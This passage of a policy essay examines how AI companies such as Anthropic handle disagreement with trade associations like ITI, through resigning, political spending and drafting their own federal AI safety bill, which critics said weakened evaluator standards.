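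Associations can also end a disagreement by removing members. In 2017 the Financial Services Roundtable, which represented banks, insurers and other financial companies, expelled 37 firms. The next year it merged with a banking association to form the Bank Policy Institute. An association of banks can take a firm position on bank regulation without needing insurers to agree.

PhRMA raised the minimum research spending it required of members in the same year, after public anger over companies that bought old drugs and increased their prices. More than twenty companies no longer qualified. A group can protect itself from its weakest members this way, but the excluded companies could go on charging the same prices. An association could also use a membership rule to remove a member that wanted stricter regulation. Nothing suggests that ITI tried to push Anthropic out.

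### Staying in the US Chamber

Most large companies that disagreed with the US Chamber of Commerce over climate remained members, and some pressed it to change its position. In 2019 it adopted a position statement more favourable to climate action, and in 2021 it endorsed a market-based approach to cutting emissions.

The Chamber's lobbying changed less than its statements. InfluenceMap called the 2019 shift "nominally more positive" and found that the Chamber had a record of opposing emissions targets and supporting new fossil fuel infrastructure. In January 2024 the Chamber sued to block a California emissions disclosure law that Microsoft and Google had publicly supported. An association's actions on the next bill are therefore better evidence of whether members' pressure has worked than its statements are.

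The companies that stayed saw more results than those that left in 2009, but only after ten years. By then, renewable energy had become much cheaper and investors had begun to ask about climate lobbying. The Chamber may have been responding to these changes more than to its members' complaints.

### When leaving makes a difference

The GMA lost many of its best-known members within about a year over an issue central to its work, and it could no longer claim convincingly to speak for the food industry. ITI lost one company out of 80, over one of the many subjects it deals with. A single departure will rarely change an association unless the company pays a large share of the budget or others are likely to follow. If OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all threatened to leave over the chip bills, ITI would have had to choose between them and Nvidia.

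A member's departure can also make an association's position worse. In the five-member example, majority voting produced a weaker code after the strictest member left. Anthropic was the only ITI member to break publicly with the association over the chip bills, so its exit may have removed the only member willing to argue for them in committee. The loss was probably small, since ITI had opposed the bills while Anthropic was a member.

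Anthropic gained publicity. Congress learned that ITI did not speak for all its members, which nobody could have told from ITI's letter. But a company can get most of this benefit by writing its own letter and keeping its seat, as Sprint did. GSK also stayed in PhRMA after dissenting in public. Resigning makes more sense when a company has already argued its case inside the association and lost, or when it can use the money better elsewhere.

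### Political committees

Anthropic has put far more money into elections than it could have been paying ITI. In February 2026 it gave $20 million, 80 times Accenture's annual ITI dues, to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group also supports export controls on AI chips and opposes overriding state AI laws unless Congress passes something stronger.

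Its main opponent, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated as an individual. It wants one national AI law in place of separate state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

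A donor to one of these groups does not have to pay for lobbying it disagrees with, at least on the main issue, so the groups avoid some of the compromises that associations make. But the groups can also make a company's position harder to read. OpenAI supported Illinois's audit law in 2026 while its president, Greg Brockman, was funding a group that opposed the legislator who wrote a similar law in New York. Brockman gave the money personally, but legislators may well have wondered whether his donations or the company's support for the Illinois law better reflected what OpenAI wanted.

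Election spending also makes disagreement more expensive. A company that leaves an association over a bill only withdraws its dues, but funding a rival campaign may prompt the other side to raise more money. Anthropic's contribution was about a fifth of what Leading the Future announced at its launch.

### Anthropic's own bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft appalled many safety advocates. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes what it would do.

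The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to prove its case to a federal court. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

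Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that Anthropic's version made it much harder to block a model and set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. CCIA had made a related complaint about Illinois's audits, pointing out that nobody licensed the auditors.

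The draft would also have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had supported laws on these subjects in California and Illinois. After the criticism, Anthropic told legislators that it would rewrite its wording on preemption, which it called "not precise enough".

Parts of the draft are defensible. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year without going to court, so the company had good reason to want a judge involved before officials could stop a product. Anthropic may also have asked for less than it wanted because President Trump had rejected calls for regulation, and a modest law might be better than none. But a narrow power to block models and a single set of national rules would suit Anthropic commercially.

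No reports indicate that an association helped write the draft. A company can weaken its own proposal to win votes, protect its business or both, so Anthropic's position is an unreliable standard for measuring dilution by others. If TechNet had written the same bill, critics would probably have blamed TechNet's least safety-minded members for its weaknesses.
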